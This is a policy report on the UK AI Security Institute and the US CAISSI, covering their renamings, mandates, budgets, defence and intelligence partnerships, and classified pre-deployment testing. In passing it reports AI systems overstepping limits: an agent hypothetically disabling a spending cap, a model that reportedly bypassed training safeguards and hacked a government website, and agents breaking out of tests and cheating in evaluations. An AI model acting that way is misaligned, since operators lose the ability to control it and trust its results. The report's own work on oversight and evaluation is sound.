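# Government AI safety institutes as a route for safety researchers into national-security work

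## What are the AI safety institutes, and why might a safety researcher prefer one to a defence ministry?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and researches the risks they pose. The British government opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides Britain with similar organisations, including France and Japan.

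The British and American institutes are civilian bodies that also deal with their countries' defence and intelligence agencies. They therefore appeal to researchers who study how AI systems go wrong and think armed forces ought to know about it, but who do not want to work for a military.

Both institutes have changed their names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. Peter Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, thought the new name better fit its focus on risks with security implications. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change follows an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of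 "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing in US law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### Founding and placement

The two institutes date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Prime Minister first announced the British institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee from Michelle Donelan, then the British science secretary. The institute opened on 2 November. It made permanent the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had spent the previous four months building, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

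The UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the institute's mission, which was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers gave the institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between government, companies, academics and the public.

Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, who attended the summit, announced the American institute. She placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to run tests. NIST gathered a consortium of outside participants around it.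 The institute was also meant to carry out duties under an executive order that President Biden had signed earlier that week. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but the institute survived.

Britain put its AI safety institute in a science ministry, and the United States put its own in a standards agency. Neither parent body commands troops or runs spies, which is why a researcher might see the institutes as an alternative to defence work. Both have since moved closer to the head of government. In July 2026 the British Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves him and his ministers collectively. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes the transfer. The US center remains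 in the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, relies on anonymous sources, so the US arrangement is less certain than the British one.

### What the institutes test, and for what

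The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A frontier model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer does not know in advance everything it can do.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To find out whether a model helps with cyberattacks, an evaluator might set it a series of increasingly difficult break-ins on practice machines and record how far it gets. Another might test the model's safeguards by trying to talk it into giving answers that its developer trained it to refuse. The Associated Press compares this work with car safety, where a US federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the measurements and sets national standards. Unlike that agency, neither AI institute can turn its measurements into a binding standard.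 A crash test also works in much the same way every time, whereas an AI evaluator may fail to find the prompt that brings out a dangerous ability. The British government conceded in 2023 that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities and might not show that its safeguards work.

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters most for models whose developers publish the underlying files, since nobody can reliably recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Early testing also lets a company fix faults before the public encounters them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. In October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express,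 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Evaluators look for two broad kinds of danger that matter to a security agency. (The British institute's original list also included social harms such as bias and manipulation.) The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. A fraudster might have a chatbot write a thousand letters in the style of a bank, or someone might ask it for help with a nerve agent. The recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions may be a larger case. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, but IBTimes UK, in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, added that investigations were continuing and nobody had established who was responsible.

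Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside what their operators intend and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent asked to clear a firm's backlog of orders might switch off the firm's spending limit because the limit slows it down. Something similar has already happened. According to The Straits Times article *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. That model acted outside its operators' intent, but the graver fear is a system that nobody can stop. This is why the British founding paper told evaluators to look for systems' ability to deceive human operators, copy themselves without help, and adapt when people try to intervene.

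A break-in at a government website by an AI system is misuse if a person wanted it and loss of control if nobody did. Security agencies have long experience of people who intend harm but little of AI systems that cause harm nobody asked for, so they may well find misuse a more natural subject. A safety researcher who specialises in loss of control therefore has reason to look closely at any job near those agencies.

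### Influence without authority

Neither institute can license a model or block its release. British ministers chose this deliberately, writing in the founding paper that the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions, and would not aim to designate any system as safe through its tests. Three years later, it still has no legal right to see a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law.

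American policy also relies on voluntary access. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, directs agencies to draw up a voluntary framework for early access. A developer that takes part lets the government examine certain frontier models first, for at most 30 days, and only then passes them to other trusted partners. Trump's order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

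Legislators in both countries want to go further, but their proposals would give the new powers to bodies other than the institutes. The British MPs want a separate statutory regulator that could pause high-risk training or prohibit deployment, with AISI supplying technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency within the Defense Department. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, the NSA would review the models, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, compulsory testing in the United States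 would be defence work, and a researcher who had chosen the civilian center to avoid such work would be removed from the tests with the most legal force.

Until then, staff at both institutes can tell a company that its safeguards fail, or tell a minister what a model can do, but they depend on the company or the minister to act.

### The researcher's choice

Armed forces are adopting advanced AI, and the US Defense Department has a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for this purpose. The faults that safety researchers study persist in military systems, where they could do more harm. For example, a model that misreports what it has done could be much more damaging in an intelligence unit than in a sales department, where it is a nuisance.

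Someone who knows about such faults can work for a defence body, such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the science organisation of the Ministry of Defence. They would work near the people who decide what to buy and how to use it. But the ministry chooses the problems and may keep the results secret, and the expertise that makes a system safer may also make a weapon more usable. A researcher who refuses such work stays free to publish and takes no part in military projects, but the armed forces then learn about AI failures from the companies that sell them the systems, or from accidents.

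The institutes sit between defence ministries and independent research, and they offer access to unreleased models and government secrets that a university or a charity cannot match. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national-security questions, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The argument is strong for weapons, because an evaluator judging whether a model's instructions for a pathogen would work needs to know what does work, and states do not share that knowledge with independent researchers.

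The British institute, the AI Security Institute, also works on subjects familiar to safety researchers. Its listed research areas include alignment (how reliably systems behave as their makers intend), control (how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned), autonomy (whether systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them), cyber misuse and safeguards. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It also gives grants, so some researchers can contribute without becoming civil servants.

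The American center offers researchers less. It receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, and has no permanent head. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The description does not mention loss of control by name, although the center's research blog has a post on a related subject, AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

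### The middle path and its four tests

On the middle path, a researcher at a civilian body does safety work that serves national security, but no military employs or directs them.

The British and American governments did not create their institutes to stand between researchers and the armed forces. That role is not among the three jobs that British ministers gave AISI in 2023. Their paper does say that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary", but it means an intermediary for AI developers, who had no clear channel for telling the government about their systems and whom competition law can prevent from sharing information with one another. The American announcement mentions partners in academia, industry, government and civil society, along with similar institutes in allied countries, but not the Defense Department. A formal link with defence came a year later, in November 2024,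 when the US institute set up a taskforce that included the Defense Department and the NSA. The taskforce's subjects ranged from chemical weapons to conventional military capabilities, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its members. Calling either institute a middle path is therefore an interpretation, and it could be wrong.

- Does the work reach military decisions? An evaluation serves national security in the relevant sense only if somebody who buys, fields or limits a military system learns of the result and can act on it. If nobody does, the researcher has in effect refused defence work and taken a government salary.
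- Does loss of control keep its place? An institute might survive, grow and serve its security partners well while it spends less and less on the failures that brought safety researchers to it.
- Can the institute publish and disagree? Outsiders can check a published result. An institute that cannot contradict its own government, or cannot say in public that a favoured system is unsafe, gives its staff little independence that a defence laboratory would not.
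- Can the researcher choose the work and refuse some of it? A civilian employer is a poor protection for someone who has to carry out whatever task a defence partner sends over.

The more influence an institute has on military decisions, the less free its researchers may be to publish or refuse work. Officials will want to keep findings that bear on live military decisions secret, so the closer the work comes to such decisions, the less of it the institute is likely to publish. A defence partner also has less reason to rely on a team whose members may turn down the next job.

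## How did "safety" become "security" in the two institutes' mandates?

When the UK government founded the AI Safety Institute, it defined both AI safety and AI security in a 2023 paper. AI safety meant understanding, preventing and mitigating physical, psychological, social or economic harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. AI security had the much narrower meaning of protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them. Under these definitions, security covered the theft of a model's files, but a terrorist's use of the model to make a pathogen was a safety problem.

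When Peter Kyle renamed the institute fifteen months later, he used "security" in the everyday sense of protecting the country and its citizens. The risk of a terrorist using a pathogen now counted as a security matter. Most of the institute's existing work could continue unchanged under the new name, so the name alone is poor evidence that the work changed.

In both countries, the institute's tasks are a better guide to its mandate than its name. The United States replaced "Safety" in its institute's name with "Standards and Innovation" rather than "Security", but it wrote national security into the institute's tasks.

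### The British texts side by side

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders. The UK government published the details that day in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), and wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

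| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's texts, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI | Build scientific evidence on the most serious risks, to help policymakers keep the country safe |
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biological and chemical science, persuasion, large-scale disinformation, acquiring weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
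| Social harms | One of four areas for testing, including bias, discrimination, psychological effects and effects on democracy | No focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for testing | Missing from the Munich announcement, present in the statement and the letter |
| Security partners | The "defence and national security community" in general | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Home Office, National Cyber Security Centre, Laboratory for AI Security Research |
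| Models to test | The most advanced systems, including open-source ones | Models from any country, open or closed |

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which the institute would run jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle immediately assigned the team to study how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, the government had announced plans to outlaw owning AI tools optimised for making such images.

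The link with defence was probably older than the Munich announcement suggested. In that announcement, the government said the institute would partner with Dstl, a Ministry of Defence body. But in the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's scientists already worked closely with Dstl on "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning scientific abilities that can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. The founding paper had also promised to draw on defence expertise. The public list of partners, with Dstl first, was new in February 2025.

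All the examples in the Munich announcement involve people using AI to do harm, so someone who read nothing else could have concluded that the government had given up on loss of control. Kyle raised the subject ten days later, telling MPs that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. However, he placed this near the end of both texts and described it as a future risk. In 2023, loss of control had ranked equally with misuse in the list of things to test.

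Ministers did drop bias, but they gave conflicting accounts of how this happened. In Munich, the government presented it as a decision about future work, saying the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the written statement, Kyle said instead that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" such questions. The founding paper contradicts Kyle's account. It listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination for early testing, and gave a method for finding bias in training data as an example of a tool the institute might build. The team may have done little of this work by 2025, in which case Kyle's statement was accurate about its practice but not about its original mandate.

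Kyle justified the change to Onwurah by saying that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an organisation. The rise in capabilities is a good reason to put more people on weapons and cyberattacks, but it does not explain why the institute should stop looking at discrimination. On that point, Kyle said his department would handle bias elsewhere, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that an AI system is fit for use).

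The Prime Minister has since broken up that department, which was central to the arrangement Kyle described to Parliament. The UK government assigned online safety and disinformation to the culture department. Its fact sheet on the changes does not mention bias in AI systems, though that work may well continue somewhere.

### Did the British work change?

Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, added that its focus had been on security from the start. Taken literally, Kyle's promise was untrue, since he announced a new team in the same speech. A more useful test is whether the institute kept doing research that didn't fit easily under "security", and its later publications provide only partial evidence of this.

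The AI Security Institute continued to research models' own behaviour after it was renamed. Weeks after the change, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* named loss of control alongside misuse as a target of its technical research. The research agenda that the government published for the institute in May 2025 had three parts, according to the trade association techUK (2025): priority risks, better evaluation methods, and AI alignment and control.

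Persuasion is a harder case, because Kyle's texts do not mention it. Ministers had listed it twice in 2023, once as a tool for malicious actors and once among the social harms. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute published a study in *Science* that used large-scale experiments to examine how conversational AI changes people's minds. Journal articles can take a long time to appear, so the study is weak evidence of what the institute chose to begin under its new name.

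Better evidence comes from June 2026, sixteen months after Munich, when the AI Security Institute released a test called RealityTest under the heading "Human Influence". It measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, in five languages and in both text and speech. An AI that passes itself off as a person could help a fraudster or a foreign propagandist, but it could also mislead a lonely user of an ordinary commercial chatbot. The narrower mandate affected work on bias and discrimination, but the institute evidently still studies some of the other issues that the founding paper had called societal impacts.

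Published work cannot show any projects that staff never proposed because the new name discouraged them, or how the institute divides its staff between subjects. A topic can stay on a website long after most of the people working on it have moved to something else.

The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and its government page adds that it develops and tests mitigations. The 2023 mission referred to "the UK and humanity" rather than governments, although the founding paper also intended the institute to inform policy. The new mission statement contains neither "safety" nor "security", and it is broad enough to cover loss of control. Britain still uses "safety" internationally, as in its June 2026 joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

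### The American tasks

The American institute had a security mandate before Trump returned to office. On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security that made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing of their models before and after release. Biden told it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. The dangers he listed were help with offensive cyber operations, faster development of biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the automated development of other models with such abilities. The taskforce that included the Defense Department followed within a month.

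Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He kept the center inside NIST and gave it six tasks, several of which resemble what Biden had asked for. The center would be industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also work on evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

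The center's focus on "demonstrable risks" dates from Lutnick's statement, which named cyber, biological and chemical dangers as examples but not autonomous behaviour. The list left room for other risks, but in June 2025 an official could easily have regarded loss of control as a risk that nobody had yet demonstrated. Lutnick also asked the center to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. An American model that concealed its behaviour from its own makers would fall outside that task.

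Other tasks concerned trade more than testing. The center would assess the state of international AI competition and the adoption of foreign AI systems, represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. In Munich, Kyle also talked about economic growth, but he did not ask the British institute to lobby foreign regulators.

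Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A month later, Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which continued much as before. Carvao is right that Lutnick framed the testing around different purposes and that the text no longer mentioned long-term risk.

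### The word "safety" in American documents

Lutnick's announcement uses "safety" only in the center's old name. Officials may already have begun to remove the word from working documents. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the members of its research consortium a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". The account of the exact wording relies on that report. The following month, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. This makes the new priority credible but does not confirm that the phrases were deleted.

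In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its framework for managing AI risks and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had included more than 280 organisations, as the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the group would continue some of its earlier work but would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of AI developed in the United States. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. FedScoop traced the new scope to a recommendation in the Action Plan and described it as continuing the trend away from safety.

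The consortium's task groups complicate that description. NIST restarted the consortium's earlier group on chemical and biological security. Another group, which has "bias" in its title, deals with misinformation, flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST therefore still treats bias and misinformation as legitimate subjects when they threaten the quality of intelligence, whereas the British government dropped bias because it did not count as a security matter.

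### What the AI Action Plan gave the center

The Action Plan gave the center more to do than Lutnick's statement had. The center was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers, build and maintain such evaluations with the security agencies, and examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The plan also made it a partner in a Defense Department research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness to attack. This brought some of the subjects that safety researchers care about back into the center's remit, although a defence agency was to lead the programme.

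The plan soon affected the center's dealings with companies. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on pre-deployment evaluations and research, it said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the plan and Lutnick's directives. The companies accepted the new terms voluntarily, so the new mandate now governs the work they have agreed to do with the center.

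The White House plan also instructed NIST to build AI incidents into the established methods for responding to cyberattacks, which led to guidance that Lutnick's three examples had not suggested. In October 2026 the center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take uninstructed actions that undermine the limits set by their operators. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. A consortium group on monitoring and containing agents, which was not among the six that NIST had announced in May, commented on the draft. By then AI agents had broken out of tests at several companies, so the risk was demonstrable and Lutnick's phrase could cover it without being rewritten.

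### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The latest American renaming came with the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* of 29 September 2026. The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, does not mention the center and gives federal agencies no new testing or safety duties. Agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts or grants, so the center's agreements with developers can presumably stay unchanged.

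Trump's motive for ordering agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" had little to do with safety or security. A week earlier, he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times also saw an attempt to improve public opinion, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

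Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and assess whether it should modify or supersede the existing definition of "artificial intelligence". A definition that covered only the most capable systems might change which models fall under laws written for AI in general, but that would require an act of Congress. Until then, the order changes the center's vocabulary but not its work.

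### Budgets

The American center's budget of $10 million a year is roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026). That sum must cover both Lutnick's six tasks and the additions in the Action Plan. The center can hardly test American models, examine Chinese ones, write guidance, attend standards meetings and also run a large programme of basic research. It has to choose among its tasks, and its choices may matter more than the official list.

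British funding rose after the change of name. In 2023 ministers had promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. In October 2026 they announced an additional £120 million. The Straits Times report gives no period for this sum, so the yearly increase is unclear. If the institute received it all in one year, its £66 million budget would nearly triple. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, an increase of a little under half. At recent exchange rates, the £120 million equals about fifteen years of the American center's funding.

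The government justified the money by citing the need to withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and the same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The security label has evidently not left the institute short of money, and it may have helped ministers argue for more. The government did not specify in its announcement how much of the new money will go to work on loss of control.

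### Substance and name

In Britain, the criminal misuse team and the end of the focus on bias were substantive changes. The institute's mandate no longer covered research on discrimination. It still covered research on deceptive models, although Kyle gave priority to criminals and hostile states. The emphasis on security partners was mostly presentational, since the institute had planned from the day it opened to use defence expertise. Since then the government has moved closer to the concerns of 2023. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, and the next day he told MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

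In the United States, the renaming of June 2025 changed more than the British one did. Lutnick kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, left out autonomous behaviour and added commercial and diplomatic aims that Biden's memorandum had not given the institute. The 2026 renaming changed only the name, but the center's management was changing at about the same time. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help him run the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed officials, that in October the White House was planning to move three of the center's senior officials there to report to the two men. If the move goes ahead, Cairncross, the president's chief adviser on cyber defence, will help decide which of the center's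 many tasks come first.

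## What do the institutes do together with defence and intelligence agencies?

Judging whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work takes knowledge that governments keep classified. A confident-sounding answer may contain an error that would ruin the product, or may be right except for the one step that real weapons programmes struggled with. Hacking is similar, since an intelligence agency knows which techniques capable states already use and can judge whether a model adds anything.

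Both institutes rely on specialists from defence and intelligence agencies. The American center brings them together in a standing taskforce, while the British institute works with several bodies separately.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. Members came from four other departments.

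| Department | Bodies that NIST named in 2024 | Relevant field |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, NSA | Military use of AI, signals intelligence, cyber operations |
| Energy | Ten national laboratories | Nuclear science, among many others |
| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protection of civilian networks and infrastructure |
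| Health and Human Services | National Institutes of Health | Biology and medicine |

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's original announcement. The update does not name the new members. NIST expected every member to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models), assess national security risks and hold red-teaming exercises. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines red teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation of an AI system. A red team plays the attacker, for instance by trying to trick a model into helping with a break-in.

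Not all the taskforce's specialists study weapons. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is one of the ten Energy Department laboratories taking part. PNNL (2024) named its representatives as Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to find out, before a developer deployed a model, whether people could use it for harmful activities. Hodas wanted to learn which safeguards new systems need. Someone at a civilian safety institute might describe their job in the same way. But Hodas also said that the laboratory's researchers had worked hard to integrate AI into every part of its mission, so PNNL has an interest in using these systems as well as testing them.

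CAISI has described one regular product of the taskforce, feedback on the center's own evaluations. In 2024 NIST also promised joint benchmarks, risk assessments and exercises, but its page on the taskforce does not list any finished ones. The members may have finished some and classified them, or published them under a single agency's name. The center and its security partners sometimes publish together, as with the guidance on AI agents that NSA (2026) announced in October.

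### What the companies hand over

Developers submit their models voluntarily, under agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release and do other research with the companies. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI said the renegotiated terms left enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI, but the administration did not disclose the details.

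CAISI disclosed that developers frequently give it models with "reduced or removed safeguards". A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so evaluators who test only the public version learn much more about its refusals than about what it can do. Its abilities matter because a criminal might get past the refusals with carefully worded prompts, and a foreign spy might steal the model's files and remove the refusals. Evaluators can measure these abilities directly when the safeguards are gone. The model is then more dangerous than anything the company sells, which is a reason to handle it securely even when none of the test questions are secret.

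By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not released. It also concluded that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did worse on accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. CAISI gave several purposes for the agreements, including voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of "the state of international AI competition". Understanding the competition has little to do with safety, since a test result showing an American model far ahead of a Chinese one is useful to a trade official even if neither model is dangerous.

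### One model, step by step

Suppose one of the five companies plans to release a newly trained model soon, and CAISI wants to know whether the model would help someone make a chemical weapon. CAISI's description of the agreements and press reports about them cover much of what would happen to the model next.

| Step | What these accounts describe | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The company hands over the model | The center gets access before release, often to a version with weakened or missing safeguards | Whether the center holds a copy or connects to the company's servers, and how long it has |
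| The center plans the test | Evaluators from other agencies may take part | Who chooses the subjects, and which agencies join for this model |
| Evaluators question the model | The agreements allow work in classified environments | The questions, the scoring, and whether this particular test is classified |
| Specialists judge the answers | TRAINS members regularly give feedback | Who decides when a weapons chemist and the center's staff disagree |
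| The company hears the findings | The agreements support information-sharing and voluntary changes to products | How much detail the company receives, and what it changes |
| Officials hear the findings | The government gains a clearer picture of what AI can do | Which officials read the report |
| The public hears the findings | The center published some assessments until June 2026 | How long the halt in publication lasted |

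Sources differ on the specialists' part in the testing. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as the group that evaluates the models, with the center overseeing it. In CAISI's own account, which is probably more exact, the center evaluates the models and people from elsewhere in government "may participate". That wording suggests the mix varies from model to model. The difference matters considerably to a civilian researcher, because defence staff run the test in the first account and advise on it in the second.

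Defence Department and NSA members of the taskforce presumably see at least the results on which they give feedback, but those results may not reach anyone who buys or fields military systems.

In the summer of 2026, officials including Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to remove the announcement of its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The center continued to test models internally and coordinate with other agencies. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the wider pattern that summer, when security officials gained influence over testing and published little about it.

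### How classified testing works

In classified testing, evaluators work on secure government systems and keep the results, and sometimes the methods, secret. Everyone who takes part needs a security clearance. The questions may be as sensitive as the answers. If an NSA specialist asked a model to exploit a particular flaw in a foreign router, anyone who saw the question would learn that the NSA knew about the flaw, so the specialist cannot type it into a service on a company's ordinary servers, where the company might read it. Either the government runs a copy of the model on its own secure system, or the company sets up a secure installation that cleared staff can use. CAISI did not specify in May which arrangement it preferred.

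CAISI also did not report how often it tests models in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW reported that the center would test the three companies' models in such environments, but CAISI had said only that the agreements support such testing. The center may have run most of its evaluations on ordinary computers with unclassified questions, and Lutnick's list of its tasks included leading "unclassified" evaluations.

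Companies also have secrets, above all the files that contain their models. In March 2026 the center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods might eventually let evaluators test a model without showing the company their questions or holding the model's files.

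Outside researchers cannot check a classified result. If the center tells ministers and company executives that a model gives no useful help with nerve agents, a sceptical chemist at a university cannot see the questions, try better prompts or score the answers herself. The evaluators may have made ordinary mistakes, such as asking the questions clumsily, misreading an answer or setting the bar for "useful help" too high. Secrecy does not make such mistakes more likely, but it reduces the number of people who might notice them, and those people tend to share an employer.

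### The NSA's own benchmark

In the United States, the civilian center is not leading a new effort to measure the hacking ability of AI models. In Executive Order 14409, which also set up the voluntary access framework, President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They are to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order lists the officials the NSA director should consult on that decision, and none are from Commerce.

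A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before other customers. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide who sees them.

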